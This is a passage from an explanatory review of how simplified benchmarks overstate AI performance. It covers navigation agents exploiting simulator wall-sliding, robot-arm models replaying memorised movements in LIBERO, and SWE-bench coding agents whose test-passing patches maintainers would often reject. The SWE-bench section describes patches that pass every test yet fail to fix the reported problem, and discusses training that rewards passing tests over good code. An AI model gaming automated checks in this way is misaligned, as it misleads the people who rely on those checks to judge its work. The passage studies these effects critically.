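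With the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, the SRCC for success was 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their success on the robot varied widely. The researchers then tested eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, with sliding on and off. The SRCC was highest, at 0.844, with no sliding and no movement error. The competition had also used no movement error, so the whole increase came from turning off sliding.

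The improvement was smaller for success weighted by path length (SPL), from 0.603 to 0.875. A failed run has an SPL of 0, and a successful run's SPL is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route the agent took. Ranking the agents by SPL put nine of the 36 possible pairs in the wrong order with sliding on, and five with it off.

### How much the rise to 0.844 proves

Nine agents are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844, and about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18. Kadian and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the best match for these nine agents and reported the match for the same nine. They had no other agents with robot results to check it against. Turning sliding off is still easy to justify, because the real robot stops when it hits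 something. Setting movement error to zero looks more like a product of the search, since real robots do move imprecisely. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error was wrong.

The real-world test was also simplified. LoCoBot's wheel and motion sensors put its estimated position off by about 40 centimetres on average, twice the allowed distance from the goal. The team replaced the robot's arm with a laser scanner, which cut the error to about 7 centimetres, and used boxes that both the laser and the camera could easily detect. As a result, the robot, like the simulated agent, nearly always had accurate information about its position. The SRCC of 0.844 measures how well Habitat predicts results under those conditions, and the agents might rank differently on a robot that has to estimate its position from wheel and motion sensors.

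The low initial correlation also has an explanation that doesn't involve reliance. Sliding made the simulated test too easy to tell the agents apart. If almost every agent scores close to 100% in simulation, there is little variation for the real scores to correlate with. This measurement problem would occur even if no agent had learned to rely on sliding.

Kadian and colleagues write that agents which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their results are mixed. Three of the nine agents were trained with sliding on, and they ranked third, fourth and sixth by SPL on the real robot. Among the agents with only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding scored 0.61, and the two trained without it scored 0.33 and 0.44. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of sliding, because the agents trained with it also practised with perfect movements, while the other six practised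 with imprecise ones. Still, if training with sliding were enough to cause disastrous failure, those three agents should have done much worse.

Their simulated results give better evidence of reliance. In a large set of scanned homes, offices and other buildings, switching sliding off lowered SPL by an average of 0.27 for the three agents trained with it and 0.17 for the other six. Those six had never trained with sliding, so most of their drop must be because collisions hinder agents less when sliding is on. The extra 0.10 drop for the agents trained with sliding may be due to reliance, although the difference in movement error affects this comparison as well.

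### A correlation of −0.475

Other researchers adopted SRCC to judge whole benchmarks. Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, used it on CortexBench, a collection of 17 simulated robot tasks. They compared five pre-trained vision networks, which turn camera images into a form that a robot's controller can use. The four real-world tasks used a robot hand or arm for actions such as pushing a cube and opening a drawer. The controllers learned these tasks from demonstrations on the real machines.

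The SRCC between CortexBench and the real robots was −0.475. The team then built simulations that more closely resembled their laboratory, with the same kinds of robot and the same number of demonstrations. They also used the last saved version of each controller instead of picking the best one, which would be impractical on real hardware. The SRCC rose to 0.895, though the paper's introduction gives 0.929.

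When each network's scores are averaged over tasks, networks that do better in CortexBench also tend to do better on the robots, and CLIP comes last in both. The figure of −0.475 doesn't contradict this, because each point in the calculation is one network on one task, so the figure mixes differences between networks with differences between tasks.

The correlation of 0.895 has the same weakness. Reaching for a point was easy and pushing the cube was hard in both the matched simulation and reality, which raises the correlation regardless of how the networks compare with one another. It falls to between 0.66 and 0.79 when calculated separately for each task from the published success rates. That is still useful agreement, but each value is based on only five networks. Developers who want to use SRCC to choose between agents should calculate it within a single task, as Kadian and colleagues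 did.

### The setting that stayed on

After Kadian and colleagues' study, most developers of navigation agents turned sliding off, but Habitat still had it on by default. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, checked the published code of six well-known methods and found that five turned sliding off. The sixth, FGPrompt, had a settings file that turned it off, but nothing appeared to use that file, so the researchers ran the program and confirmed that its agents were sliding.

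The task was image-goal navigation, in which an agent gets a photograph taken somewhere in a building and has to find the spot by comparing the photograph with what its camera shows. An agent called DEBiT did this with a large vision network pre-trained to estimate how the positions of two cameras differ. Its published success rate was 94%. FGPrompt had reached 92% with a much smaller network and no pre-training, which suggested that an agent could learn to compare the pictures just by being rewarded for reaching the goal.

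Monaci and colleagues trained both kinds of agent themselves under identical conditions. They called the FGPrompt design ChannelCat, because it stacks the colour channels of the two pictures and processes them as one image. The table gives the success rates. (One sentence in their paper labels the realistic setting "Sliding=True", but the realistic setting is False.)

| Training | Test | DEBiT | ChannelCat |
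|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | With sliding | 90.5% | 83.6% |
| With sliding | Without sliding | 59.5% | 54.6% |
| Without sliding | Without sliding | 81.7% | 31.7% |
| With sliding, then retrained without | Without sliding | 79.6% | 65.7% |

### Dividing DEBiT's 31 points

The DEBiT agent that trained with sliding had a success rate of 90.5% with sliding and 59.5% without it. This removal test alone can't show how much of the 31-point drop comes from reliance on sliding, because a building is also harder to get through when walls stop the robot.

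The comparison agent, trained without sliding, succeeded 81.7% of the time in the harder world. So the loss can be divided as follows:

90.5 − 59.5 = (90.5 − 81.7) + (81.7 − 59.5)

31.0 = 8.8 + 22.2

The 8.8 points are roughly how much worse an agent does in the harder world, even after training in it. The other 22.2 points are the gap between two agents of the same design in the same test, whose only known difference is whether they trained with sliding. That gap is the best estimate of how much the agent trained with sliding relies on it. The task doesn't require sliding, since the comparison agent does well without it.

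The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. When the DEBiT agent trained with sliding failed, it had usually run out of time, as had the ChannelCat agent trained with sliding. Monaci and colleagues found that most of ChannelCat's time-outs happened far from the goal, with the agent stuck against an obstacle.

Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Over the 994 test runs whose outcomes Monaci and colleagues analysed, the random choice of runs would move the difference by about 4 points either way. Training the same design twice can also give different results, and the paper gives only one result for each condition. As a hint of how much this might matter, DEBiT scored 83.7% instead of 81.7% when the researchers gave it a different memory and trained it again without sliding.

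They don't report how the comparison agent performs with sliding switched on. With that number, one could compare how much each agent's performance drops when sliding is switched off, and check whether the comparison agent is simply a better navigator with or without sliding. Zhou and colleagues' results on tool use allow this kind of comparison.

### ChannelCat learned more in the easier world

For ChannelCat, the same calculation would give an absurd reliance of minus 22.9 points, because the agent trained with sliding scored 54.6% in the harder world and its comparison agent scored only 31.7%.

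The problem with this comparison is that the agent that could not slide never became a competent navigator. Monaci and colleagues found that it ended most runs before it was close enough to the goal. They suggest that during training it kept getting stuck on walls and seldom reached the last few metres of a route, so it rarely saw the view in the goal photograph and had few chances to learn how the photograph related to what its camera showed. The agent that could slide reached more goals and so had more to learn from.

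They tested this idea by taking the vision network out of each agent and training a small network to estimate, from the vision network's output, where the goal camera had stood relative to the robot. The estimate was within 2 metres and 20 degrees in 41.6% of cases for the agent trained with sliding, and in 31.9% for the agent trained without it. Training with sliding had improved the agent's vision, even though sliding is unrealistic. DEBiT showed no such benefit, probably because its vision network was already good at comparing pictures and did not change during navigation training.

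The ChannelCat agent trained with sliding nevertheless relied on it. Its success rate rose from 54.6% to 65.7% after another 100 million training steps without sliding, on top of the original 500 million. This retrained agent is a better comparison than the one that never learned to navigate, and the difference suggests that relying on sliding lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points. Some of that difference may come from the extra training, since Monaci and colleagues didn't train any agent for another 100 million steps with sliding left on.

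These results also changed the conclusion researchers could draw from FGPrompt. With sliding on, the small agent without pre-training came within 7 points of DEBiT, which made pre-training look almost unnecessary. When both agents were trained and tested without sliding, DEBiT was 50 points ahead.

### Other cases where simpler training helped

Like ChannelCat, the agents in *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) learned more in a less realistic world. Joanne Truong, who had earlier worked on the LoCoBot study, and her colleagues compared two ways of simulating four-legged robots. They trained some agents in a detailed simulation that calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second, and others in a crude simulation that ignored the legs and moved the whole robot to its next position.

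The agents trained in the crude simulation did better, even in tests in the detailed one. In one comparison, with a robot called the A1, they succeeded 62.1% of the time, against 24.2% for agents trained with detailed physics. On a real Spot robot, the agent from the crude simulation completed all five test routes, while the agents trained with detailed physics completed between one and three.

Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The crude simulation ran much faster, so its agents got ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. The detailed simulation also gave its agents more inaccurate physics to depend on, and they adapted to those errors. When the researchers moved one group of these agents to a second detailed simulator, their success rate fell from 49.8% to 22.3%.

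Five routes are too few to give a reliable success rate on the real robot. Spot also comes with its maker's software for turning a commanded speed and direction into leg movements, so the agent did not need to control the legs. The crude simulation did not let robots slide along walls, and a robot stayed where it was if its next position would cause a collision. The researchers had simplified leg movement, which other software would handle in real use, but kept the rule about walls, which the agent had to learn.

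Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found a similar benefit in much simpler worlds. They wrote their own versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and added random disturbances, so that a move occasionally led somewhere the normal rules forbid. They trained some agents in the normal game and others in the disturbed one, then tested both in the disturbed game. In many of the 60 variations, the agents trained in the normal game scored higher.

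This happened mainly when the two agents had tried mostly the same moves in the same situations during training. When their experience differed a lot, the agent trained in the disturbed game tended to do better. Bono and colleagues compare this to a tennis player who practises indoors, which works well unless the outdoor match includes a shot the player has never faced. Their main results come from agents that store a separate value for every move in every situation, which is only practical for small games, so the link to robots in buildings is still speculative.

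### Retraining instead of rebuilding

DEBiT and ChannelCat did rely on a simplification, but neither needed the full rebuild that Brooks had predicted. Retraining brought DEBiT to 79.6% without changes to its design or vision network. That was about 2 points below the agent that had never used sliding, a difference that could be due to chance. For ChannelCat, starting in the simplified world and then retraining gave more than twice the success rate of training without sliding from the start.

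One result supports Brooks's argument that components come to depend on each other. Monaci and colleagues also tried to keep half of the ChannelCat agent and train the other half from scratch. Keeping the vision network worked to some extent, with 38.5% success after further training. Keeping only the part that remembers and chooses actions gave 6.1%, because that part had learned to read the output of one vision network and was nearly useless with a new one. Retraining takes less work than Brooks expected because it adjusts all the components at once, whereas his programmers would have had to rewrite each module by hand.

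Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, repaired agents without retraining them. They tested six published agents that follow spoken-style directions, such as going downstairs and stopping by the kitchen table. Turning sliding off lowered the agents' success rates by between 11.7 and 36.1 percentage points. The highest-scoring agent, OmniNav, fell from 67.5% to 31.4%.

This is also a removal test, but it has no comparison agents, so the loss could come from reliance on the simplification or from a harder task. One of the six agents, ETPNav, has a routine for trying other directions when it is blocked, and Pham and colleagues switched that routine off in all their runs. The 15.4-point drop they measured for ETPNav may therefore be larger than a user of the complete agent would see.

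Individual runs provide better evidence. Among runs that succeeded with sliding, 44 to 91% of those with a collision failed without sliding, depending on the agent, compared with 11 to 42% of those without a collision. Routes with collisions may have been harder in other ways, but the difference is what one would expect if agents relied on walls to guide them.

The researchers then added a small program that checks each forward step before the agent takes it. If the step would hit something, or the agent has already been blocked at the same spot and angle, the program turns the agent towards open space, moves it forward and returns control to it. Across five of the agents, this recovered between 49 and 81% of the success lost without sliding, and OmniNav's success rate rose from 31.4% to 60.7%. Most of the gain came from runs in which the agent had been stuck.

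The agents could therefore have completed many of these routes by turning away from the wall, which suggests that they relied on sliding. The added program uses depth cameras facing in all directions, so it has information that an agent may lack. But for one agent, ETP-R1, the researchers also tested a version that intervened only where the agent had already been blocked, and it recovered as much success as the full program. This version used the depth cameras to choose which way to turn, but not to foresee collisions.

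Neither Pham and colleagues nor Monaci and colleagues tested their repairs outside simulation, on a physical robot. Turning off sliding removes one unrealistic feature of the simulation but leaves others. For example, in most tests of agents that follow directions, nothing in the building moves except the agent. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) names this as a limitation of the field. It also reports that the agents it tested in real buildings had serious difficulty, even in types of building that are common in their training data.

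Sliding remains in use. *Image2Sim* (2026) describes a new navigation simulator whose collision rules include sliding along obstacles. Of the papers with standard results that Pham and colleagues surveyed, only three state whether sliding was on. Readers of the others can't tell whether an agent that reaches its goal two times in three would succeed as often with sliding off.

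## Robot-arm models tested on fixed table-top scenes

Sliding was a single simulator rule that developers could switch off. LIBERO, the most widely used simulated test for robot-arm models, is simplified by its choice of test scenes, each of which closely repeats a training scene.

The programs tested are vision-language-action models, which receive camera pictures and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output the next small movements of the arm and gripper. Once the arm has moved, the model receives new pictures and continues. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a well-known example, OpenVLA. Its developers started from a language model that can also process pictures. They divided the range of each component of a movement into 256 steps and gave each step its own symbol, so the model can output movements the same way it outputs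 words. It learned from more than 970,000 recordings of robots at work to output the recorded movement for a given picture and instruction. Before a test such as LIBERO, developers train it further on demonstrations of the tasks in the test.

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has 130 simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each recorded by people steering the arm. Most developers test on 40 of these tasks, in four groups of ten. In LIBERO-Spatial, the arm has to pick up the right one of two bowls that differ only in position. In LIBERO-Object, it picks up a different item in each task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same places and changes what the arm should do with them, and LIBERO-Long has tasks with several steps. Developers usually train a model on demonstrations of the same tasks they test it on. According to *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the objects'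 starting positions in testing differ from those in training by amounts that a person can hardly see.

### A test built for another purpose

Liu and colleagues studied lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and loses access to the earlier training data. They measured how well a robot learned each new task and how much it forgot of the old ones. Familiar scenes are suitable for measuring forgetting, since a robot that has forgotten a task will fail even where it once succeeded. They trained on all the tasks together only to set an upper limit for the other methods. Later developers routinely prepared for the test this way, and a high score after such training is weak evidence that a robot can handle new scenes.

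Some researchers still use LIBERO to test transfer. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) describes training a model on 90 of the tasks, then training and testing it on the usual 40. This can show whether the earlier training helps with new tasks, although the final test still uses the same scenes as the final training.

One of the original results suggested a problem with the instructions. When Liu and colleagues replaced the instructions in LIBERO-Long with labels such as "Task 5", the robot learned about as well as before. They concluded that the sentences only served to tell the tasks apart.

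### Where the old movement stops working

Zhou and colleagues took three models trained on LIBERO and changed one feature of the tasks at a time, with 50 attempts at each task. The "different task" row covers new combinations of objects and actions that all appear in the training data. The table gives average success rates over the 40 tasks. (These averages come from the results for single tasks, because a few of the paper's printed averages don't match them.)

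| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| Objects restyled | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Instruction reworded | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Background replaced | 68% | 41% | 52% |
| Objects moved | 0% | under 1% | 21% |
| Different task | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The "OpenVLA" column may contain results for an improved version, OpenVLA-OFT. Fei and colleagues measured success rates of 76.5% for the original OpenVLA and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT on unchanged LIBERO.

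Restyling a bottle or rewording the instruction doesn't change which movement is correct, so a model that only repeated the movement it learned in training would still score well. The high scores in those two rows therefore can't show that a model recognises bottles or understands sentences. Moving the objects or asking for a different task usually makes the learned movement wrong, and the scores collapse.

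The 21% average for π0.5 is also misleading, because after the objects had moved, the model succeeded at least 88% of the time on seven tasks and at most 2% of the time on 28. It may have succeeded on some tasks because the old movement still worked, or because the new layout resembled something in its broader training.

A score of zero doesn't explain why an arm failed. Zhou and colleagues show arms following nearly the same path after someone had moved the target, removed it or replaced it with an unrelated object. An arm told to pick up salad dressing picked up the alphabet soup standing in its place. When the instruction was "xxx", it still fetched the salad dressing. If an arm had reached for the target in its new place and missed, that would have suggested that the new reach was hard. The paper's examples are illustrations, without a count of how often each behavior happened.

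Fei and colleagues found the same behaviour when they changed the target named in the instruction but left the scene unchanged. Success fell nearly to zero, and in almost all the runs they examined, the arm carried out the original task. For instance, it picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter. The training had included picking up butter in another LIBERO-Object task, but all the demonstrations in this scene were of picking up the soup.

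### Do the models ignore pictures and words?

These models do use their cameras. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera pictures with black frames, success fell to almost zero. Three models that still received the picture from the arm's wrist camera succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3% of attempts. Even LIBERO's tiny variations require some correction as the arm moves. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) describes a system that acts by recalling demonstrations. Its success rate was 13 to 43 points higher when it responded to the cameras than when it replayed a demonstration from start to finish.

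Fei and colleagues found that rewriting the instructions lowered success by an average of 25 points across ten models. The wording therefore had some effect, which doesn't fit their broader claim that models tend to ignore instructions completely. The loss depended heavily on the group of tasks. With rewritten instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on LIBERO-Object and 53.2% on LIBERO-Goal.

LIBERO-Goal uses one scene for all ten tasks, so a model can't infer the task from the image. In LIBERO-Object, the scene is enough to identify the task, and Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well there without instructions as with them. The models had learned to rely on a regular link between scene and task. That link doesn't exist in a kitchen, where a person at the same table may want the butter today and the soup tomorrow.

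### Moving the camera but not the object

A model can fail on an altered scene because it has memorised which movement goes with which scene. Or it may find the object in the image but calculate its position on the table using a rule that works for only one camera position. The new scene may also be harder, with the object partly hidden or farther away.

Moving the camera distinguishes a model that replays a memorised movement from one that relies on the camera. The object stays where it was, so the memorised movement would still succeed. Fei and colleagues tested this change and six others on ten models. The table shows the results for three of the models.

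| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | Same design, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| Picture quality | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |

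The version of OpenVLA-OFT with only a fixed outside camera lost 78.5 points when that camera moved, while the version that also has a wrist camera lost 37.4. We would expect this if the models depended on the outside camera's position, because moving that camera doesn't change the wrist camera's view. But a wrist camera doesn't fully protect a model, since π0 has one and still fell to 15.8%.

Some of the changes are large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, or around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, which can hide an object that was in plain view. Some of the drop in performance could therefore come from the tasks being harder, rather than from the models relying on the fixed scenes.

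The layout scores are much higher than LIBERO-PRO's scores for moved objects because the layout category mixes two changes. Some scenes only added other objects, which hardly affected several of the models, including π0. Other scenes moved the target, and performance dropped significantly. π0's score of 70.4% combines both kinds of scene, so it doesn't show this difference.

A model may fail at a new instruction because it repeats the task it was trained on or because the new movement is too hard. Researchers can help separate these causes by removing the object the model learned to pick up. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports this test in LIBERO scenes. Given new instructions, the models tended to perform the trained task instead. Every model did better on the same instructions once the trained task's objects were removed. This should have made little difference if the models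 had failed only because the new movement was too hard. Removing the objects also made the scene less cluttered, but clutter alone had done little harm to several models in Fei and colleagues' test.

### Varied scenes as a remedy

Randomisation helped Jakobi's robots, and Fei and colleagues tried a version of it on OpenVLA-OFT. They replayed the original LIBERO demonstrations in scenes with new camera positions, lighting, backgrounds, image noise, instruction wording and extra objects, and kept the runs that succeeded. Further training on more than 20,000 of these recordings raised the model's success rate with a moved camera from 55.6% to 92.8%.

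The retrained model can serve as a comparison agent. It succeeded in more than nine out of ten scenes, so the new views can't have made most of them too hard. The 37-point difference is a rough estimate of how much the earlier model relied on the familiar camera position. This estimate is probably too high, because the researchers chose training views only 5 degrees from the test views and didn't give another copy of the model the same amount of extra training on unvaried scenes.

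Training of this kind can remove reliance on the camera without changing the memorised movement. The new recordings all showed the old movements, performed in front of a different background or camera. Fei and colleagues left out moved targets because they couldn't automatically generate reliable movements for them. The recordings didn't vary the arm's starting pose either, and success with a new pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3%. To teach an arm to reach for a bowl in a new place, developers need demonstrations of different movements, which are harder to produce than different pictures.

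### Newer models

The low scores for new starting poses have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% on that part of LIBERO-Plus and 87.8% overall, after training on the benchmark's official demonstrations. π0.5 reached 85.7% overall in the same comparison. An arm can therefore handle the altered poses, although *ΔWAM* names moved cameras and large rearrangements of objects as remaining problems.

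ABot-M0 did fairly well without training on altered scenes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that it scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on all 10,030 altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus. The best score among the models that Fei and colleagues tested without varied training was 69.6%. The difference between ABot-M0's two scores doesn't measure reliance alone, because Fei and colleagues had removed tasks that all or most of their models solved. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) also reports that in six of the seven categories, the official instructions end with a label for the change, such as "table 1". A test of backgrounds or camera positions therefore also changes the wording slightly, which could lower the score of a model that is sensitive to wording.

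The results in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) contrast most sharply with those from 2025. A new model trained only on LIBERO did better than π0.5 on the LIBERO-PRO tests where repeating the movement learned in training fails. It succeeded in 57.5% of attempts with moved objects and 57.4% with a different task, compared with 21% and 1% for π0.5. It did worse where that movement still works, scoring 60.2% with restyled objects and 73.3% with reworded instructions, compared with about 96% for π0.5 on both.

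The alterations lowered the new model's score by 7 to 15 points in each group of tasks, which implies a score of roughly 70 to 77% on unchanged LIBERO. A developer who compared only ordinary LIBERO scores would have chosen π0.5, which scored 97%. As with the invented booking assistants S and R, which model is better depends on how often the real setting matches the test.

Other 2026 results still show models doing worse when the test setup changes. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rate of a version of the GR00T N1.7 model fell from 63 to 46 to 29% as the camera moved farther from its usual position. It stayed at about 61% when the instructions were reworded, but fell from 61 to 42.5% as typing errors in them became more severe. A stable score under rewording is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores its instructions.

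### From altered scenes to physical arms

None of these results establishes that a model that scores better on LIBERO-PRO or LIBERO-Plus will also do better on a physical arm. To find out, researchers would have to run the same set of models on the benchmark and on the arm, then calculate SRCC, the correlation that Kadian and colleagues used for navigation agents.

Researchers have made similar comparisons with other simulators. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between models' success at picking up objects in simulation and their results on 752 real-world picking tasks. *REALM* (2025), a simulator with 15 kinds of altered conditions, also reports a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. Its developers worked to match the simulated pictures and arm control to the real ones, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to LIBERO.

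In a physical setting, several things are also likely to change at once. When Fei and colleagues moved only the camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3% of attempts, and when they changed only the starting pose, it succeeded in 39.1%. When they changed both, it succeeded in 19%, slightly below the 22% expected if the two effects were independent.

*STRONG-VLA* (2026) includes a small test of varied training on a real arm. OpenVLA-OFT put a cube on a plate or a carrot in a bowl in 18 of 20 attempts under normal conditions, and in 11 of 20 when the camera picture was rotated. After training with disturbed pictures and instructions, it succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts under each condition. Ten attempts per task are too few to tell whether the training caused the drop from 18 to 16 under normal conditions.

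Adding nonsense words to the instruction reduced the untrained version's successes from 18 to 1. In LIBERO-Object, the same design had hardly needed an instruction. The tasks and training data differed, but the contrast suggests that a model's insensitivity to language in LIBERO comes at least partly from its training scenes and may not carry over to a real table.

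## Coding agents tested on tidy issues and automatic checks

Etzioni argued in 1993 that software is a real environment, and SWE-bench, the best-known test for coding agents, is built from real software. The agent has to fix bugs that people reported in popular open-source projects, working in each project's own code. But the benchmark simplifies how the agent learns about the problem and how an evaluator judges the answer.

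### How SWE-bench sets a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in 12 Python projects. The researchers kept requests that maintainers had merged into the main version, that resolved an issue (a written bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code with and without the fix, and kept only cases where at least one test went from failing to passing.

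The agent gets the issue text and a complete copy of the project from before the human fix, often with thousands of files. It edits the code without seeing the new tests. The evaluator applies the edits as a patch and runs the tests that the human fix turned from failing to passing, along with others (a median of 51) that check whether existing features still work. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes.

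Claude 2, the best model in 2023, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Developers later mostly reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. Human reviewers created it by removing invalid tests and issues that gave too little information.

Their selection made the scores more trustworthy but also made the evaluation tidier. At work, a developer may describe a bug in one line, and nobody has written a test for the fix yet. A colleague reviewing the patch can also ask for changes to code that works.

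### Maintainers judge the same patches

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, replaced the automatic check with human reviewers in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). Four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written contributions on GitHub without knowing who or what had written each one. The contributions came from five models, the oldest a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers either accepted each contribution or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

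The main analysis counted a patch as accepted only if it passed the automatic tests and a maintainer would merge it. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 issues, it found only one where a valid patch had failed them.

Maintainers can disagree about whether a patch is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

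adjusted acceptance = share of tasks with an accepted patch ÷ 0.68

A model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%, because its rate is half that of the human solutions. The automatic scores need no adjustment, since all the human solutions pass the tests.

Acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score with the adjustment and 34.9 points below it without. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

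The 68% is quite uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. By the standard formula, the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 15 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human solutions, which were already part of their projects. If that made them more willing to accept those solutions, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

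The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap could reflect that person's standards or the project's.

Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, despite passing every test.

METR also calculated each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a person would need. To do this, METR fitted a curve to each model's success rate against task length and found where it crossed 50%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes when the automatic check judged success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. GPT-5's was 39 minutes by the automatic check and 2 minutes by the maintainers' judgment.

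The fall from 50 minutes to 8 looks much worse than the 24-point gap partly because of how the time horizon is calculated. When success declines slowly with task length, lowering the whole curve a little moves the 50% point to much shorter tasks. SWE-bench Verified also covers a narrow range of task lengths, so METR had to extend the curves beyond the data. METR is confident that the automatic check greatly overstates the time horizon, but the exact number of minutes is much less certain.

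### A lenient check or a reliant agent

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon fell because a different judge scored the same patches. METR's result is therefore evidence that the check is lenient and passes work the project would send back. It isn't a sim-to-real gap, because the two scores use different measures, and METR ran no removal test that could have revealed reliance.

A lenient check can still lead to reliance. If developers train a model to pass tests, or keep whichever version passes the most, they don't reward code that others can easily maintain. Testing whether this happened would require comparing two copies of a model, one trained on test results and the other on maintainers' decisions. METR didn't do this, but its results suggest that passing tests and writing good code are partly separate skills. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet but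 wrote code of substantially worse quality.

Better tests can catch some of the bad patches without human reviewers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that leading agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by about 11 to 17 points when tests were added. Two agents that both used Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 10.8 and 16.2 points, so the size of the drop also depends on the software around the model. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a subset of problems that models often failed, and reports that at least 59.4% of them have tests that reject correct solutions.

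Each agent METR tested submitted its patch once and couldn't revise it, whereas human developers usually get comments and try again. A patch that needed only a small change in style therefore counted as a failure. METR doesn't claim that the agents are incapable of passing review, and thinks better prompting and feedback could solve many of the problems.

The review was also artificial. The issues were old, and the maintainers couldn't run the automatic tools that normally check a pull request. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier on the agents. The study covers 95 of the 500 tasks and no model newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so it can't show how often maintainers would accept patches from current agents.

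The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, a METR researcher, expects even a tenfold gap to close quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, a model would need about 8 to 17 months to make up the sevenfold difference in Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon. That estimate assumes that time horizons grow as fast under maintainer review as under automatic tests, and METR's data are too noisy to show whether they do.

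### Bug reports in users' words

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) kept the automatic check but changed what the agent reads. It first examined 718 opening requests that developers sent to coding agents, taken from a public collection of real sessions. In 88% of them, the developer only stated the problem, sometimes with minor extras such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and its harder companion, SWE-bench Pro, were that sparse. The developers also wrote casually, while most of the benchmark issues read like formal reports.

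The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark issues to match. A language model sorted each sentence by the kind of information it gave and rephrased the text in a casual style. For a bug, the kinds were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce it, details of the user's system, and anything else. The team could then leave out one kind at a time while keeping the code and tests the same. An earlier project, *Saving SWE-Bench*, had also turned formal issues into user-style requests, but Kim and colleagues point out that it changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the scores.

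All seven models did worse with the realistic requests, by 6.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and MiniMax M3 from 34.1% to 30.1%. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, although its lead over the next model was only half a point. Scores fell more on bug fixes, by an average of 9.1 points, than on new features, where the average drop was 3.7 points.

Casual wording alone made no significant difference for any of the four models in the more detailed tests. Leaving out the extras, the system details and the steps to reproduce a bug lowered success by a further 1.8 points on average, and leaving out the desired behaviour as well lowered it by another 8.0 points. The agents evidently didn't need formal prose or, on average, several parts of a tidy bug report.

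The 8-point loss is harder to interpret. If a developer asks an agent to fix a server that crashes on empty input, the agent could make the server ignore the input or return an error message, and the hidden tests may accept only one of these. A skilled programmer could guess wrong too, so a wrong guess doesn't show that the agent relies on tidy issues. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how well people do with the short requests or train a comparison agent on such requests.

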